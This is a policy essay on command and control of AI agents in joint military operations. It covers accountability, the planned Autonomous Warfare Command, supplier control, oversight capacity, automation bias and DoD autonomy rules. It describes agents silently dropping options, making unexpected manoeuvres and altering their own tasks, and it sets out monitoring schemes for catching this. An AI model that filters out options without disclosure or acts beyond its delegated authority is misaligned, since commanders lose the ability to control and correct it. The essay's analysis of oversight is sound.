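Commanders have to know what their subordinates can do, and agents' abilities are uneven. Nichols cites tests in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. He therefore wants the military to certify agents for particular tasks instead of relying on a general score.

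Nichols thinks an agent's share of the responsibility falls on the commander who fielded it, even for tasks that agents gave each other and no human wrote. A captain answers for how she uses the authority she receives, and the military can retrain, relieve or punish her, but an agent has no career to lose and, in law, no guilty mind. Nichols wants to stop people from being able to "hide behind what their agents did".

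He proposes a trial in which about six officers each command a unit of agents for a year. Each unit would have ten people, including a lawyer, an officer who certifies the technology and five non-commissioned officers. The units would start with intelligence and cyber work and would not use physical force. They would keep records of model versions, orders, the tasks agents received and every human intervention. The Pentagon would count its agents as it counts other forces, recording who has authority over them and which missions they have qualified for.

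His practical evidence is thin. He runs dozens of agents in his basement to look for underpriced computer hardware. He acknowledges that this experience doesn't carry over to combat, and that when his agents fail he loses only his own money.

Nichols's concession about responsibility supports the best reply to him. Mission command gives subordinates the freedom to change a task partly because they have to answer for how they use it. A captain who takes her ship to the wrong beach will have to explain herself, and she knows this when she decides. An agent faces nothing comparable, so there is less reason to give it that freedom. Calling an agent a subordinate also makes it easier to say that the agent made the decision, which is the excuse Nichols wants to rule out. The dogs don't help his case much either, because the Army gives the mission to a team that includes a human handler, who is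 supposed to understand it.

Commanders also build trust in an agent differently than in a human subordinate. A commander who has worked with a lieutenant for a year has learned something about how far to trust that lieutenant. But an agent's model can be replaced overnight, and every copy may have the same hidden flaw, a danger that Nichols himself raises.

Treating an agent as an ordinary tool also has problems. A drill has one user, but an agent may divide a request among five other agents, and it would be unfair to hold the naval clerk who typed the request responsible for everything those agents did. Nichols is right that a commander should accept responsibility for the whole group before it starts work.

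A joint staff could adopt most of Nichols's procedures without calling the agent a "subordinate", since aircraft also have test records, readiness reports and written limits. The staff should be much slower to let an agent change its own task. Nichols's trial units would each have their own agents, so his plan doesn't need to address loaned agents. The task force officer who accepts the Air Force agent seems the right person to answer for its use, provided he can refuse it. The Air Force would still answer for how well it built and tested the agent.

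### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon wants a new headquarters for uncrewed systems. In April 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that he would soon announce a sub-unified command for autonomous warfare, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. A sub-unified command is a joint headquarters inside a larger combatant command. On 30 September he instead announced a full combatant command, the Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the military's twelfth, as Peniston (2026) reports in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*.

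*U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth promised to "fuse procurement with operations at scale". This would blur the usual line between the services, which buy equipment, and the combatant commands, which use it. Each service will also set up a component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

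A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the way. Its chief executive is Owen West, who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, and its chief operating officer is Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. Both report directly to Hegseth. West works on resources and strategic risk, while Strasiser works on how troops would use the systems in combat. On 30 November they sent senior leaders a one-page memo with these dates, according to Vincent:

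| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the joint force and direct the services on robotics careers |
| 31 December 2026 | Discuss the proposed buying and service-like powers with Congress |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the first permanent commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach an initial operational capability |

The Pentagon expects to get the start-up funds from a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. According to Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, it was doubtful in late October whether the bill would pass.

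Vincent's accounts of the announcement and the memo don't include a rule for who controls a drone unit once it joins a joint commander's operation, but an earlier Senate proposal does.

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill under which the president "may establish" a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026). Senator Tim Kaine, who supported the amendment, called it "permissive, not mandatory" (Defense One, 2026). The committee also describes its bill as permitting the command, although Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* presents the provision as a mandate.

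The robotics commander could take operational control of forces in another combatant command's area only if that area's commander transferred control or the defense secretary ordered it. He would set up smaller headquarters under the regional commands' operational control and continue to fund them. In the evacuation, the regional commander could put uncrewed boats under the task force without giving up control to the robotics command, but the local headquarters would depend on that command's budget.

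The Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force would each provide a component of the robotics command. The command would set interoperability standards for uncrewed systems, which could help with the separate architectures the Air Force and Navy now use. It would also run operational tests and could receive authority to buy small quantities of equipment for experiments and first use, under contracts of up to $20 million.

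### Does either plan cover staff software?

Neither plan clearly covers an agent that only does staff work. The Senate bill defines robotic and autonomous systems as including uncrewed aircraft, vessels and ground vehicles, swarms, and the "associated" AI. It doesn't mention planning or office software. The word "including" could allow for some other systems, but a flight-scheduling agent that works mainly with crewed aircraft fits the definition poorly. The bill also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so the Army's network-defence agents would probably stay outside the command.

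The Pentagon's plan seems similar. Hegseth's announcement was about autonomous and robotic assets, and the November memo's mission is to build and sustain "unmanned capabilities". The Air Force agent in the example would most likely stay with the Air Force and the task force.

This could split closely connected agents between two organisations. Suppose a planning agent tells an uncrewed boat to collect people from the southern beach. The software that steers the boat would have to meet the new command's standards, but the planning agent might not have to. If the boat goes to the wrong place, each side could blame the other's software. The new command should at least set the format and meaning of any task that a staff agent may send to an uncrewed vehicle.

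### Objections to a separate command

Most published criticism is of the Senate's version, although much of it would also apply to Hegseth's. The Air & Space Forces Association, which campaigns for the Air Force and Space Force, argued in its *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision* (2026) that the services should develop uncrewed systems alongside the crewed equipment those systems will work with. The letter quotes David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who wants to organise forces around objectives rather than types of hardware. He thinks a separate command would create "a new seam in command and control" and complicate tasking, priorities and communications.

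The limit on operational control partly addresses the concern about extra coordination, since regional commanders would normally keep the forces in their areas. But they could still have to negotiate with a second headquarters about money and equipment. The association has an interest in keeping drones within the Air Force, but it may still be right about the extra coordination.

Responsible Statecraft's *Critics slam idea to create US combatant command for robots* collects other objections. Jennifer Kavanagh of the think tank Defense Priorities expects the command to duplicate existing work and to be costly to set up and maintain. Justin Logan of the Cato Institute thinks it would act as a sales team for robots. According to Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute, many future systems will be part of an individual soldier's equipment, which doesn't suit central control. The Pentagon had considered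 cutting the number of combatant commands from eleven to eight.

The objections to centralised control are strongest for small drones that a platoon carries and uses by itself, and weaker for common standards, which the services have struggled to agree on their own. Priebe and colleagues support joint solutions to joint problems but recommend experimenting with different command arrangements before making large changes. Project Agincourt plans to go from announcement to working headquarters in a year, which leaves little time for such experiments.

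### The company behind the model

The company that runs the Air Force agent's model has no military authority, but it can change how the model responds, retire the version the Air Force tested, or cut off access. Nichols argues that agents on a company's servers answer to both the company and the unit, and "only one can be the commander". He wants units to run models they control.

Distance is a problem even when the company cooperates fully. Priebe and colleagues warn that operations that rely on planning, approval or action from outside the region may be particularly vulnerable when communications are under attack. An agent whose model runs in a distant data centre has the same weakness.

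The Pentagon banned Anthropic's products over a dispute about who controls a deployed model and what the military may use it for. The Pentagon's demand to use Claude for any lawful purpose has a reasonable basis, since a supplier with a veto could stop a commander from carrying out a lawful order. Anthropic's two limits, on lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, are also reasonable, because companies can normally choose what they sell and for what purpose, and officials may interpret "lawful" very broadly.

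Two former officials assess the wider question in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks Congress should set the limits, instead of leaving the executive to decide alone what counts as unlawful surveillance. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the United States benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

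Nguyen reports that the June memorandum also demands that no company be able to disable, degrade or materially change a fielded system without the government's knowledge and approval. This would stop a company from switching off the Air Force agent during the evacuation without permission. But someone in government other than the task force commander could give that approval. If an Air Force contracts office approved a new version on Tuesday night, the commander might first hear about it when Wednesday's schedule looked strange. The contract should require the company to keep the tested version running during an operation, and the Air Force should get the commander's agreement before approving a change.

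The government is also signing up rival suppliers so that it doesn't depend on one. This is sensible, but a second model is only useful as a backup if the staff have tested the agent on it before the evacuation, because they won't have time during it.

### A rule for conflicting orders

In the Bill Sponsor text, regional commanders keep operational control until someone with the authority transfers it. A joint staff could apply this rule to each running copy of an agent. One named officer would hold operational control of the copy until that officer or a common superior recorded a transfer. The copy would follow the task force commander's priorities. Other staffs could send it work but couldn't rewrite its instructions.

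Two valid orders can still conflict. At 13:00 the naval staff tell the agent to put parts for the ship on a transport aircraft that leaves at 14:00. At 13:10 the land staff tell it to put wounded soldiers on the same aircraft, which doesn't have room for both. The agent shouldn't automatically follow the later order, because which message arrives last can depend on who has the better connection. It shouldn't decide by rank either, because a senior officer in one component has no general authority over another component's work.

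The agent should keep the existing booking for now, tell both staffs about the conflict and ask the officer who holds operational control to decide. If loading has to start at 13:40, the agent should give the officer that deadline. If the officer doesn't answer in time, the agent should apply the task force commander's written priorities. If those put the wounded first, the soldiers get the aircraft and the agent tells the naval staff to find another. If the priorities don't cover the case, the original booking stands and the agent alerts a duty officer.

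Orders to stop need a different rule, because waiting may be dangerous. A component commander should be able to immediately stop any action that affects her forces, and the officer with operational control should decide whether to resume it. The land commander could take her soldiers off a flight she thought was unsafe, but she couldn't cancel the Navy's cargo. Stopping a medical flight can also hurt people, so the agent should at once alert someone who can arrange another aircraft.

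The task force commander should write these rules into the order that accepts the agent. Otherwise, the naval and land staffs may each assume that their own requests come first.

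## How can a commander keep control of many fast agents?

An officer with ten minutes to spare can settle a dispute over one aircraft, but this is much harder when the next proposal arrives 30 seconds later. Suppose the agents working on the coastal evacuation send the task force staff 120 proposals an hour, such as new pick-up times, changes of aircraft and requests for fuel. If each takes 90 seconds to check, one officer can check 40 an hour, leaving 80. By the end of an eight-hour shift, 640 are waiting. Checking them would take another 16 hours, and by then most would be out of date.

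Three officers could just about keep up if the proposals arrived evenly and nobody took a break. But two proposals might conflict in a way the software doesn't detect. If the staff share out proposals at random, those two have about a two-in-three chance of going to different officers, and each officer may approve one that looks fine by itself.

The rate of 120 an hour is also modest. Two of the tools in the Air Force's DASH tests each produced over 6,000 solutions in an hour, which would take one person 150 hours to check at the same pace.

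### How many systems can one person supervise?

Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested 42 US Navy personnel on a simulation in which one person monitored and redirected 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight. With 16 missiles, people did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of what was happening. The study suggests that performance drops when a person is busy more than about 70% of the time.

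The 70% figure is probably more useful to a joint staff than the number of missiles, though nobody has shown that it holds for reading agents' proposals. If it does, an officer should spend at most 42 minutes of each hour checking, which is enough for 28 proposals. The evacuation would then need five officers to check 120 proposals an hour.

How many vehicles one person can control depends mostly on how often each one needs help. Greg Search, a US Air Force major and test pilot, writes in *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) that he can fly one drone if he is landing it with a joystick, and potentially hundreds if he is managing patrols in fixed areas. His estimate comes from experience, not measurement, but simple arithmetic gives a similar spread. If each drone needs one minute of attention in every ten, one person can in principle look after ten, or seven at the 70% limit. If each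 needs one minute in every two hours, one person can look after 120, or 84 at the 70% limit.

Search also describes a pilot who is chasing an enemy fighter and can give her uncrewed aircraft only one instruction every five minutes. If she has four of them and each needs an instruction every ten minutes, she can give only half the instructions they need.

These sums hold only if the vehicles need help at different times, but in a joint operation they often need it together. When the port closes, Army, Navy and Air Force agents all replan within the same minute, so a staff that copes in an average hour may be overwhelmed when its decisions matter most.

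### Over-reliance on machine advice

A tired or hurried reviewer can keep up by approving everything. People also trust software too much even when they have time to check it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave people a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event that needed a response, the people using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people working without an aid. When the aid recommended the wrong action, people followed it about 65% of the time, even though accurate instruments in front of them showed it was wrong.

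The experiment is old, and the task was much simpler than planning an evacuation. A modern agent also explains its advice, which could help a reviewer find a mistake or make it more persuasive. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a person and a program together catch more than either would alone, because the people with the aid seem to have partly stopped looking for themselves.

Scepticism doesn't necessarily protect against this either. In the user study for *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, the 13 participants, all employees of a research lab, rated their trust in language models' answers at only 3.6 out of 7 on average, and their habit of verifying those answers at 5.3. These ratings were self-reported, and none of the participants had 80 more proposals waiting.

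A staff could measure its over-reliance on agents by planting a few wrong proposals in a training exercise and counting how many the officers approve. If they approve four out of ten, adding a second reviewer may help less than expected, because both reviewers may trust the same agent.

### What a final approval leaves out

Suppose the agents read 400 reports overnight and give the task force commander two options in the morning. He can bring people to the port by bus or collect them from the southern beach. An agent has dropped a third option, a disused airstrip inland, because the only report on the runway was four days old. The commander compares the two options carefully and chooses the beach. He has made a real decision, but no person decided against the airstrip, and he doesn't know it was an option.

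Jovana Davidovic, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) that this problem is so serious that some agents have no place in decisions about lethal force. She objects to language-model agents that combine battlefield data or manage a battle, but accepts that other military agents may remain compatible with human control.

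She identifies four features that make these agents useful. They take the initiative, for example by sending a drone for another look without asking. They interpret messy material such as patrol notes and radio transcripts. They break a commander's goal into smaller goals and reorder them as things change. They keep a memory that affects how they interpret the next report.

She argues that each feature also moves authority from people to software. An agent that decides when it has enough evidence, or when to consult a human, makes choices that a person used to make. An agent that turns "get the civilians out by Friday" into a list of smaller goals has restated the commander's intent in its own terms. Because of its memory, an agent may respond differently to two situations that look identical to the officer watching it, and the officer can't easily tell whether it has relevant information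 or has made a mistake.

Governments negotiating under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have a draft text that calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". People disagree about what that requires, so Davidovic proposes that, at minimum, a person's judgement must be part of an ordinary explanation of why the outcome happened. Why a force struck one target and not another usually depends on the data and how someone interpreted it. If agents did that work, she concludes, a human's final approval explains very little about the outcome.

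She compares this to a police officer who tells a prosecutor that the accused was seen nearby and owns the type of gun used in the crime, but leaves out a video that proves he was elsewhere. The prosecutor makes the final decision to charge an innocent man, but the officer's omission explains why she does.

### Does the argument hold?

This argument works well against the claim that a final approval is enough by itself, but it is less convincing as a case that people can't have meaningful control over these agents at all.

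Human staffs filter information too. A commander has never read all 400 reports, and a tired captain could have dropped the airstrip for the same reason. Davidovic could answer that the captain is a person exercising judgement, so human judgement would still explain the outcome. That difference is real, but staff filtering also means that signing off on decisions gave commanders less control than people supposed, even before anyone used agents. Staffs' existing checks, such as questioning the captain or asking another section for its view, may partly work for agents.

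The commander could have asked to see every site the agents considered and why they rejected the others. An agent's stated reason may not be what led to its choice, but the list would at least have shown him the airstrip.

Davidovic finds it hard to imagine how people could oversee agents as they work without relying on another agent, because there is too much to follow. That seems right if people have to follow everything, but they can also check a sample. If the agents are wrong about 1% of the reports they reject, an officer who reads 100 rejected reports at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one mistake, and one who reads 300 has a 95% chance. Sampling won't necessarily save the airstrip this morning, but it can show the staff that the filter has a fault.

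She also says that a language model will interpret even the explicit rules programmers write for when the agent must consult a human. This is true of rules in the agent's written instructions, but not of a booking system that can't release an aircraft without an officer's code. Her recommendations include parts of the orchestration that no language model interprets, so she seems to accept that some fixed controls can work.

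There is also little public evidence of how far militaries have adopted such agents. Davidovic's main example is Anduril's Lattice, but she notes that nothing public shows it has a language-model agent at its centre. She also quotes the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which promised to develop agents for battle management. That project, Agent Network, is closer than Lattice to the kind of system she describes.

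She rejects a ban as unrealistic. Instead, she wants militaries to develop better tests, limit how far human judgement can be from the outcome, and stop treating human approval as their main protection where it can't have much effect.

### Approval at set points

One remedy is to ask people for fewer decisions, and to ask earlier. In the evacuation, the commander could first approve the list of possible pick-up sites, then the rule for ranking them, and finally the plan. If each approval took ten minutes, all three would take half an hour. The first would probably have kept the airstrip on the list, because he would have seen that it was missing or that an agent proposed removing it.

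*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* calls the usual arrangement outcome-based supervision, because users see only the answer or a rough plan. Its prototype shows the plan as a chart of subtasks. A user can open any subtask to see what the agent did, run one part by itself, or select a few subtasks and ask for changes. The program then regenerates only the selected subtasks and fits them back into the plan. An officer could use this to question the airstrip's removal without having the agents rewrite the bus timetable.

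To avoid distracting the model, the prototype gives it only the selected part of the plan and a description of the inputs and outputs. The trade-off is that the model won't have the reason for avoiding the airstrip if that reason is elsewhere in the plan.

Approval at set points suits plans that change a few times a day, but not a helicopter that has to turn to avoid a storm before the next approval. The staff also has to guess beforehand which decisions will matter, and agents that reorder their own work may make an important choice between two points.

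### Limits fixed beforehand

The commander can instead decide what agents may do without approval. For example, they might be allowed to change a pick-up time by up to 20 minutes but not to alter a medical flight. Ordinary software applies the limits, so nobody has to read the proposals that fall within them. If 96 of the 120 proposals fall within the limits, one officer can review the other 24 in 36 minutes of each hour, or 60% of the time, which is below the 70% threshold.

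The limits have to cover totals as well as single actions. An agent that delays the same pick-up by 20 minutes six times has delayed it by two hours without breaking a limit on each delay. People also set limits for the situation they expect, so a rule that keeps buses on the main road no longer makes sense if the road floods.

Limits set by different services may also be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose the Army forbids its helicopters to carry civilians after dark, and the Navy doesn't allow helicopters on the damaged ship until a repair team finishes at dusk. Each rule is sensible, but together they leave no time for the flight. Before the operation, the joint staff could test the combined limits in a simulation to find such conflicts. During the operation, an agent that finds no permitted option should report which two rules conflict, so that someone with authority over one of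 them can decide whether to relax it.

### Intent written into software

Elise Annett and James Giordano, who work on military technology at the US National Defense University, want something more flexible than fixed limits. They argue in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* that a request to approve a particular strike comes "far too late", because algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that restrict the choice. But approving every earlier step would give up the speed that makes AI attractive, so they would build the commander's intent into the software from the start.

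They call the proposal SYNTHComm and describe it in the language of signal processing, where engineers split a sound into low and high frequencies. A(*f*) is the agent's activity at each frequency. Low frequencies are things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent and policy, and high frequencies are quick reactions to local conditions. W(*f*) is a weighting that strengthens or weakens each frequency according to the mission, the acceptable risk and the circumstances. Applying the weighting to the activity produces S(*f*), what the system actually does. If it works like the equaliser on a stereo, the formula would be:

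S(*f*) = W(*f*) × A(*f*)

If the agents react too quickly, a commander would reduce the weight on quick reactions, much as a listener turns down harsh treble on a stereo. The agents would then stick more closely to the original plan.

The formula leaves out most of what a programmer would need. Unlike a sound, a decision to send the tiltrotor to the beach has no frequency that anyone can measure, and the article gives no method for assigning one. It's also unclear how a weight would affect a single choice. If W is 0.2 for quick reactions, the tiltrotor must still either go to the beach or stay. Annett and Giordano are working on representing degrees of control with fuzzy logic, a kind of mathematics that allows a statement to be partly true, but the software would still need a rule for turning those degrees into a decision to go or stay.

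The article also defines S(*f*) in two different ways. In the text, it is the system's behaviour after the weighting, but in the diagram's caption it is the supervisory constraints, which would be an input from people.

A deeper problem is that how fast something changes doesn't show how much it matters. When an agent turns a boat away from swimmers, it is reacting quickly to local conditions, and a commander would want that reaction to keep its full weight. An outdated assumption about where the road runs changes slowly, so the weighting might preserve it.

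The proposal also doesn't specify whose weighting applies when a joint force has several commanders. The land commander might want agents to react quickly to people arriving on the beach, while the naval commander wants the ship's schedule to stay stable. Averaging their weights would give the agents priorities that neither commander chose.

Annett and Giordano are probably right that commanders should put more work into designing the conditions in which agents decide. A simpler way to do this would be to write a short list of priorities with numbers attached, like the half-hour limit on delaying fuel to help the wounded. Before the operation, the staff could test the list on past cases to see whether the agents choose what the commander would have chosen. The list would be less flexible, but officers could read it and argue about it.

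### Supervision by exception

In supervision by exception, agents act on their own and people check only the cases that the software flags as unusual. Suppose six of the 120 proposals each hour are bad, and the software flags 80% of the bad ones and, by mistake, 10% of the good ones. An officer then has about 16 proposals to check, of which about five are bad, and needs about 24 minutes. This is much less than the three hours needed to check all 120, but about 1.2 bad proposals an hour, or twelve over a ten-hour day, go through without anyone looking at them.

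The 1999 experiment suggests that officers can't be relied on to notice those twelve themselves, because people with an aid missed about four in ten of the events it failed to flag. Randomly checking some unflagged proposals would help. Davidovic also points out that someone supervising an agent judges whether it is working as expected, which is different from judging whether the beach is the right place to go. Some supervisors may know very little about beaches, and they may need different training.

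The method depends on somebody monitoring the agents once they are in use, and the Pentagon doesn't always seem to have planned for that. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October audit for which GAO surveyed ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and six said their teams had identified risks in using their project in operations. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the Pentagon has more than 300 in total, so the survey doesn't show how common this gap in planning is.

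### An unexpected turn

Exceptions are harder to define when an agent is supposed to find solutions that people didn't expect. Search discovered this in autumn 2025 while testing the YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet that he was the first Air Force pilot to operate. In the first live flight of the shared autonomy software on one of these aircraft, the agent had the simple task of holding a set altitude and speed while staying inside an area on the map, choosing for itself which way to turn.

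It made what Search calls an inappropriate turn. He took over and sent the aircraft onto a heading the team had planned beforehand, to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn and a collision. A conventional autopilot could have flown the task by following fixed rules, and a human pilot would have used common sense. The test team also had an expert on call, which a pilot in combat won't have.

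Search concludes from this that operators are too quick to treat unexpected behaviour as a fault, because in older aircraft it usually was one. If they override everything they don't understand, he argues, the agent will be "just another drone". He wants a manual for supervising agents that covers many types of aircraft, as the Air Force's manuals for flight testing and medical evacuation already do.

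The manual would classify tasks by how hard they are for the agent, which may differ from how hard they are for people. In one of his examples, part of a patrol area closes. A human pilot barely notices the new shape, but the agent may start cutting across the corner to cover more ground. Simulators could map how reliable the agent is at different tasks. The manual would also rate a task as harder when the operator has little time to give commands. He recognises that training data may not match conditions in combat, and that a bug in the latest update can undo any amount of good training.

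He also considers alternatives, but argues that telling operators to "expect the unexpected" would be too vague to help and that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is the wrong place for detail about how an agent handles a boundary. He has reviewed the three volumes of operating manuals that Air Combat Command has drafted for these aircraft, and says no guidance yet teaches operators to judge whether an agent's surprising behavior is clever or a malfunction.

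The manual is a good idea, but an operator often won't have time to work out whether a surprising action is good or a mistake. She then has to weigh the harm of overriding a good action against the harm of allowing a bad one. Suppose overriding a good turn wastes one minute of flying, and the Air Force would give up 10,000 minutes of flying to avoid one collision. The operator should then override any surprising turn with more than a one in 10,000 chance of causing a collision, even if nearly all such turns are good. When the agent suggests an odd but harmless patrol route, she can wait and see. Search's manual could include such thresholds, and his own intervention fits them well.

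An Air Force manual would also reach only some of the people who need it. As Search notes, the shared architecture could in theory let the same agent fly aircraft belonging to other services or allies. A Navy officer who takes over one of these jets mid-flight should know what the Air Force has learned about how it behaves in unusual situations.

### When contact is lost

Of these remedies, only fixed limits and built-in intent work without a communications link. When an ordinary uncrewed aircraft loses contact with its pilot, it follows a fixed set of actions that people approved beforehand, so everyone knows roughly where it will go. An agent can do more than that, and someone has to decide how much more to allow.

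Suppose an uncrewed Navy boat is carrying people from the southern beach to the destroyer when its radio fails. A reasonable set of rules might be:

| Authority | After contact is lost |
|---|---|
| Avoid collisions and look after the people on board | Continues for as long as necessary |
| Finish the current trip | Continues if the destroyer is where the boat expects it |
| Start another trip to the same beach | Ends one hour after the last contact |
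| Go to a different beach | Ends at once |
| Use another unit's fuel | Ends at once |
| Give tasks to other agents | Ends at once |

The boat keeps the authority it needs to avoid causing harm and, for a limited time, to finish work that a person has approved. It loses the authority to commit anyone else's resources, because it has no current information about what those resources are doing. The time limit should depend on how quickly the facts go out of date. An hour may be fine for a calm beach but far too long if fighting is getting closer.

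This is nearly the opposite of mission command, where a captain who loses contact may have more freedom to act. People don't yet have comparable grounds for trusting an agent's judgement when nobody can correct it.

Stopping can also be dangerous. A boat that turns back to the beach whenever its radio fails could leave people there who should be on the ship. If an enemy learns that the boats stop working when they lose contact, it can end the evacuation by jamming their radios. The commander therefore has to set the rule for each task by weighing the harm of continuing under old orders against the harm of stopping.

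A joint force can also lose only some of its links. Suppose the land commander has tactical control of the boat but can't reach it, while the destroyer can. The destroyer can relay the land commander's orders, and any commander should be able to tell the boat to stop before it hits something. But the destroyer shouldn't start giving the boat new tasks just because it can reach it. If the task force commander wants control to pass to the destroyer when the land commander's link fails, he should write that into the order beforehand and specify how long after the failure it happens.

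When the boat regains contact, it should report what it has done and wait for the current plan before resuming its full authority.

### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. The central rule of the revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

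The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and it doesn't require a human to approve each use of force. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. In a semi-autonomous system, the operator selects the targets, though the software may find and rank potential targets and control when the weapon fires. Breaking Defense (2023) quotes Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, as saying that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

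The public often hears a simpler version of the directive. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". If that means a person approves each action, it doesn't match the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon.

The constraint on autonomous weapons is mostly an approval process. Three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve most of these weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. They check, among other things, that the system has passed realistic tests and that trained operators can understand it and switch it off. If the weapon can't keep to the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator.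 Without a radio link, it can presumably only end the engagement.

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review, and neither do certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. A weapon that has already passed needs a new review if its algorithms, missions or surroundings change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. This is one of the few existing rules that would require a review after an important software update, but the directive lets officials decide when a change is big enough.

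Most of the agents in the evacuation fall outside the directive, which doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities, or autonomous systems that aren't weapon systems. The uncrewed boat would be exempt because it is unarmed, and the agent that schedules aircraft would be exempt because it isn't a weapon system.

It is less clear whether the directive covers planning software that affects the use of force. It covers software inside a weapon that ranks targets for an operator, as part of a semi-autonomous system. But one could argue that a separate program at headquarters that ranks targets and passes the list on isn't part of a weapon system, even though Davidovic thinks this early work decides the outcome. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole software chain as a weapon system in its own right. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions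 Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) proposes updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

Treating the whole chain as a weapon would close the gap, but it could require review of a lot of software. A weather agent affects which targets an aircraft can reach, and few people would want three senior officials to review it. A narrower test might be whether the software removes or ranks options for the use of force.

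Allied forces in the same operation may be working under differently worded policies on human supervision of AI. An article on command responsibility in The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares several of these policies. Britain's policy on military AI calls for "appropriate human oversight", though its wider framework also refers to "meaningful human control". NATO calls for appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 states jointly supported "meaningful human control", but Australia was not among them. An American and a British officer could reasonably disagree about whether the same agent has enough supervision, so a coalition would do better to agree on who must approve what than on whether to use the word "appropriate" or "meaningful".

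### NSPM-11

President Trump ordered an update to the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days to issue it and required him to review the directive every year. The update is supposed to ensure that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". According to CSIS, this is the first time the directive has had a fixed schedule for revision.

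The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals" through whom authority passes to accomplish a lawful objective. On a plain reading, an agent can't be one of the links, whether or not people call it a subordinate. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable at every level of command for obligations such as protecting civil liberties. Nguyen and Horowitz note that this leaves accountability for AI inside the military instead of with outside regulators.

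It is less clear what an agent has to do to "respect" the chain. The phrase could mean refusing orders from people without authority, or stopping when a commander says so. It could also be aimed at suppliers, since the memorandum separately demands that no company be able to disable a system that troops depend on. The memorandum doesn't define "operational authorities", but in a joint operation they would presumably include operational and tactical control. The Navy agent on the destroyer would then have to recognise that the land commander can move the ship this afternoon but can't use its fuel.

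The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can watch what a system does and what results, and can correct it when necessary. This describes a human on the loop, but it sets no time limit for the correction. A staff that finds the twelve bad proposals the next morning can still correct the system, but by then the aircraft have flown. Nobody can watch or correct an agent that has lost contact, so a useful update would have to specify what limits apply until contact is restored.

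The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. Searches in early December found no published update, though the Pentagon may have issued one without releasing it. Vincent's account of the November memo on the Autonomous Warfare Command lists deadlines for robotics careers, legal powers and a commander, but none for new rules on autonomy. Unless the Pentagon has replaced it, the 2023 directive remains in force and still excludes software that isn't part of a weapon system.

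## Who answers when agents from several services cause harm?

On Thursday morning, the agents in the coastal evacuation send two buses across a bridge that can't carry them. The bridge collapses and eleven people die. Army engineers had reported cracks in it two days earlier, but their report went into an Army database that the route-planning agent couldn't read. The Air Force had built that agent on a commercial company's model, and the land commander's staff had told it to find the fastest road to the port.

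Asking who is responsible could mean at least four things here.

A *commander's duty to account* covers everything that happens on the mission. The task force commander has to explain the deaths to his superiors, and they can remove him for loss of confidence without proving that he broke a rule. This duty is broader than the accountability in the June memorandum, which covers censorship, bias and surveillance, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026).

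*Criminal liability* belongs to individual people. A prosecutor normally has to prove what a particular person did and what that person knew or intended.

Under the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which the United States has ratified, a country bears *state responsibility* for all acts by members of its armed forces and may owe compensation if they break the convention's rules. The country is responsible whether the Army or the Air Force made the mistake. But an accident doesn't always break the law, so the country may owe victims' families nothing, although it can choose to pay them.

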